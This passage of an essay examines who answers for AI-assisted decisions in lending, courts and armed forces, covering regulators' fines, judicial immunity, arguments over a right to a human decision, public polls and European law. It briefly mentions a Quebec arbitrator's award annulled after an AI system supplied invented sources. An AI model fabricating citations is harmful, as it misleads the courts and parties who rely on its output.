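Finance has the most developed system for avoiding both outcomes. A bank cannot pass its legal duties to its software supplier, and in Britain regulators also require it to name a senior manager for each area of the business. If something goes wrong there, they can penalise a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its accounts to a new computer system, and many customers were locked out. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million, and in 2023 they fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank supervised its supplier properly. The system was not AI, but the rule would also apply to a lending model. The rule closes most of Matthias's gap because the manager answers for testing and supervision, which a manager can control, and not for each output.

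An American who suffers discrimination by a lender can sue for her losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. Since a rule change in 2026, however, she generally has to show that the lender intended to discriminate.

On paper, military law puts more responsibility on individuals. A US Army regulation makes commanders responsible for everything their command "does or fails to do". Under international criminal law, commanders are also guilty if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing war crimes and did not try to stop or punish them. That rule applies only when a subordinate commits a crime, which a drone cannot do. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander personally committed a crime, which usually requires intent or knowledge, so an officer who trusted a wrong file would probably escape conviction.

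Armies also leave gaps in accountability when people make every decision. The Pentagon punished nobody for the 2021 Kabul strike that killed ten civilians. Eight years after the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, the United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed, without admitting liability.

Software could make military accountability easier by leaving a record of how decisions were made. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, argues that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, while an AI system can log what information it considered and which options it rejected. Such logs would give investigators evidence to hold a commander to account, which is a good reason to require them. But they help only if the military discloses them, and the Pentagon had still not published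 its findings on the Minab school strike nine months later.

Judges must usually give reasons for their decisions, and a higher court can overturn those decisions, but the loser cannot sue the judge for damages. On 12 August 2026, a federal court in Nevada applied this rule to a judge's alleged use of AI. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself in his divorce, had sued the state judge, Mari Parlade. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Parlade had rejected five of his motions in a single document because they lacked a required phrase. Phillips said the phrase was there but not in capital letters, and took this as proof that an AI system had read the motions and nobody had checked.

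The court dismissed the case without deciding whether Judge Parlade had used AI. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*, quotes the court's reasoning that issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, so immunity applies even if the judge relied "wholly" on AI, as Phillips alleged. Berman adds that nothing in the decision supports the allegation. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* points out that the ruling does not give judges permission to delegate.

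Immunity is a sensible result, because without it every angry litigant could sue the judge, and judges would have reason to favour whoever seemed most likely to sue. The proper remedy is an appeal, but an appeal works badly if nobody knows that a machine made the decision. Phillips had only a capitalisation error as a clue, and a better system would not have made it. The Quebec court could annul an arbitrator's award for delegation to AI because the invented sources revealed the delegation. Courts that want appeals to provide accountability should therefore record how they used AI and share that record with the parties.

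### The right to a human decision

Some writers think that accountability after the event is not enough, and that people have a right to a human decision. In war, this is the dignity objection to autonomous weapons, a version of which Sparrow (2016) defends in *Robots and respect*. A reply in the same journal, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that weapons everyone accepts show the enemy no more respect than autonomous ones do. Outside war, the dignity argument is strongest when a decision condemns someone, as a criminal sentence does, and weaker when it approves something like a car loan.

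A more practical argument is that people should be heard. Katyal, in *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a 27-year-old woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities, whose public care funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 when a contractor started using a secret algorithm. She could no longer afford to stay in her family home. A federal court ruled in her favour because the contractor had not disclosed which factors counted or given individual reasons. A human official applying a secret formula should also have lost on the same grounds. The ruling supports a right to reasons and a chance to challenge them, both of which a machine's owner could provide.

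Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) summarises an argument from legitimacy. De Oliveira argues that a court has the authority to bind people only because a human judge has written reasons for the particular case and can defend them. Like Ebrahimi Afrouzi, De Oliveira thinks that accuracy cannot replace such reasons.

Governments give power to bodies that their overseers only partly understand. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws lessons from how American law controls expert agencies. Congress must give an agency a clear principle to follow. The agency must hear the people affected and give its true reasons, not plausible ones it thought of afterwards. Courts can check that it did so without being experts themselves. Caputo is writing about AI that helps regulate AI, but the same conditions would suit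 an AI system that decides benefit claims. The requirement to give true reasons would be the hardest for an LLM to meet.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, is the best-known critic of the right to a human decision. *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) argues that neither accuracy, participation, individual reasons nor wider social effects justify a general right. Huq argued that people are often less accurate than machines, give reasons that hide their motives, and treat individuals as members of groups. Huq instead proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would require designers to build in protections for fair procedure, privacy and equality that people could enforce in court. According to Katyal, Huq thinks the American constitution protects only weakly against these problems, so legislators would probably have to create such a right.

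Suppose officials wrongly refuse 10% of valid benefit claims and a machine wrongly refuses 5%. A claimant who insists on an official doubles her risk of being wrongly refused. Now suppose the machine decides and anyone it refuses can appeal to a person. If half of those wrongly refused appeal and 80% of them succeed, only 3% of valid claims end in refusal. Some invalid claims will also succeed on appeal, and people who are ill or cannot read the refusal letter are the least likely to appeal. Still, the example supports a right to appeal to a person with the power to consider new evidence over a right to have a person decide first.

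Huq's alternative is hardest to apply where nobody learns whether the decision was right, as when a lender refuses an applicant. It also does little to address the objection that a machine shouldn't set prison sentences, however accurate it is.

### What the public accepts

That common objection may be weaker than it sounds. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia gave Americans descriptions of legal proceedings with either a human or an AI judge. Participants rated the AI proceedings as less fair. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and when its decision was easier to understand. In some comparisons, participants rated AI proceedings with these features as no less fair than human proceedings without them. They preferred human judges mainly because they believed people were more accurate and thorough, not because they thought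 only a person could listen.

If so, opinion could change as machines improve. But the participants were reading short stories about defendants and had nothing at stake, so a real defendant who has just lost a case may judge differently.

Polls find majorities against automated decisions in all three fields. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey, about two-thirds of Americans were uncomfortable with banks using algorithms to decide whether they qualified for a loan, and 91% wanted a way to correct wrong data. In 2018 the Pew Research Center found that 56% thought it unacceptable to use automated risk scores for parole. In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries at the end of 2020, 61% opposed autonomous weapons. Two-thirds of the opponents said such weapons would cross a moral line, and about half said nobody would be accountable. All three polls predate today's AI agents, and the parole poll also predates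 modern LLMs.

Opinion also depends on the task. In a 2025 Pew survey, 70% of Americans wanted AI to play at least some part in searching for financial crimes. People seem to accept AI that looks for suspicious cases more readily than AI that decides what happens to the suspects, though a bank may freeze an account as soon as its software flags it.

### Where the law draws the line

Rules in Europe go furthest, and they protect people unevenly across the three fields.

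| | Lending | Courts | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covers automated refusals | Covers civil matters; a separate directive covers criminal justice | Does not apply to national defence |
| EU AI Act | Credit scoring of individuals is high-risk | Tools that help judges apply the law are high-risk | Exempts systems used only for military purposes |
| Council of Europe convention | Each state chooses how to cover private lenders | Covers public courts | Excludes national defence |

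Article 22 of the GDPR covers only "solely" automated decisions, though since the SCHUFA ruling a score that a bank follows closely can count as one. European regulators had already advised that token human involvement does not exempt a decision, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change it. China gives people a similar right to refuse significant decisions made only by automated means. Britain loosened its rules with a 2025 law that lets companies automate most decisions if they inform people and allow them to contest the result before a person. The law keeps the stricter rule mainly for sensitive data such as health records.

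The AI Act regulates the system itself. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. Users must appoint overseers with the necessary training and authority, and people affected can ask what part the system played in a decision. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges but not replace them. The Act requires capable overseers but not evidence that they improve decisions, and the experiments on human review suggest that capable overseers often do not.

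The Act also has an exemption for systems that do not materially influence a decision. *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) cites this provision as a sign that the Act focuses on a system's role in decisions more than its technology. The supplier of a tool that summarises case files might argue that the tool only does preparatory work, though its summaries could still influence the ruling.

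These duties do not yet apply to lenders or courts. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Mark and Morison had already argued that the EU, the United States and China have been softening their rules since 2024 to encourage innovation, despite having very different worries about AI.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed it. The convention requires states to offer remedies for human rights violations and to ensure that people get enough information to contest decisions that rely substantially on AI. Like the AI Act, it does not cover defence. The Act's stated reason is that international law is better suited to regulating weapons, but the experts in Geneva have until the end of 2028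 to agree on a text. Until then, an LLM that ranks targets for a European army will be subject only to the law of war, national law and the army's own instructions. Detailed European rules will apply from December 2027 if a bank uses the same LLM to help refuse a €5,000 loan.
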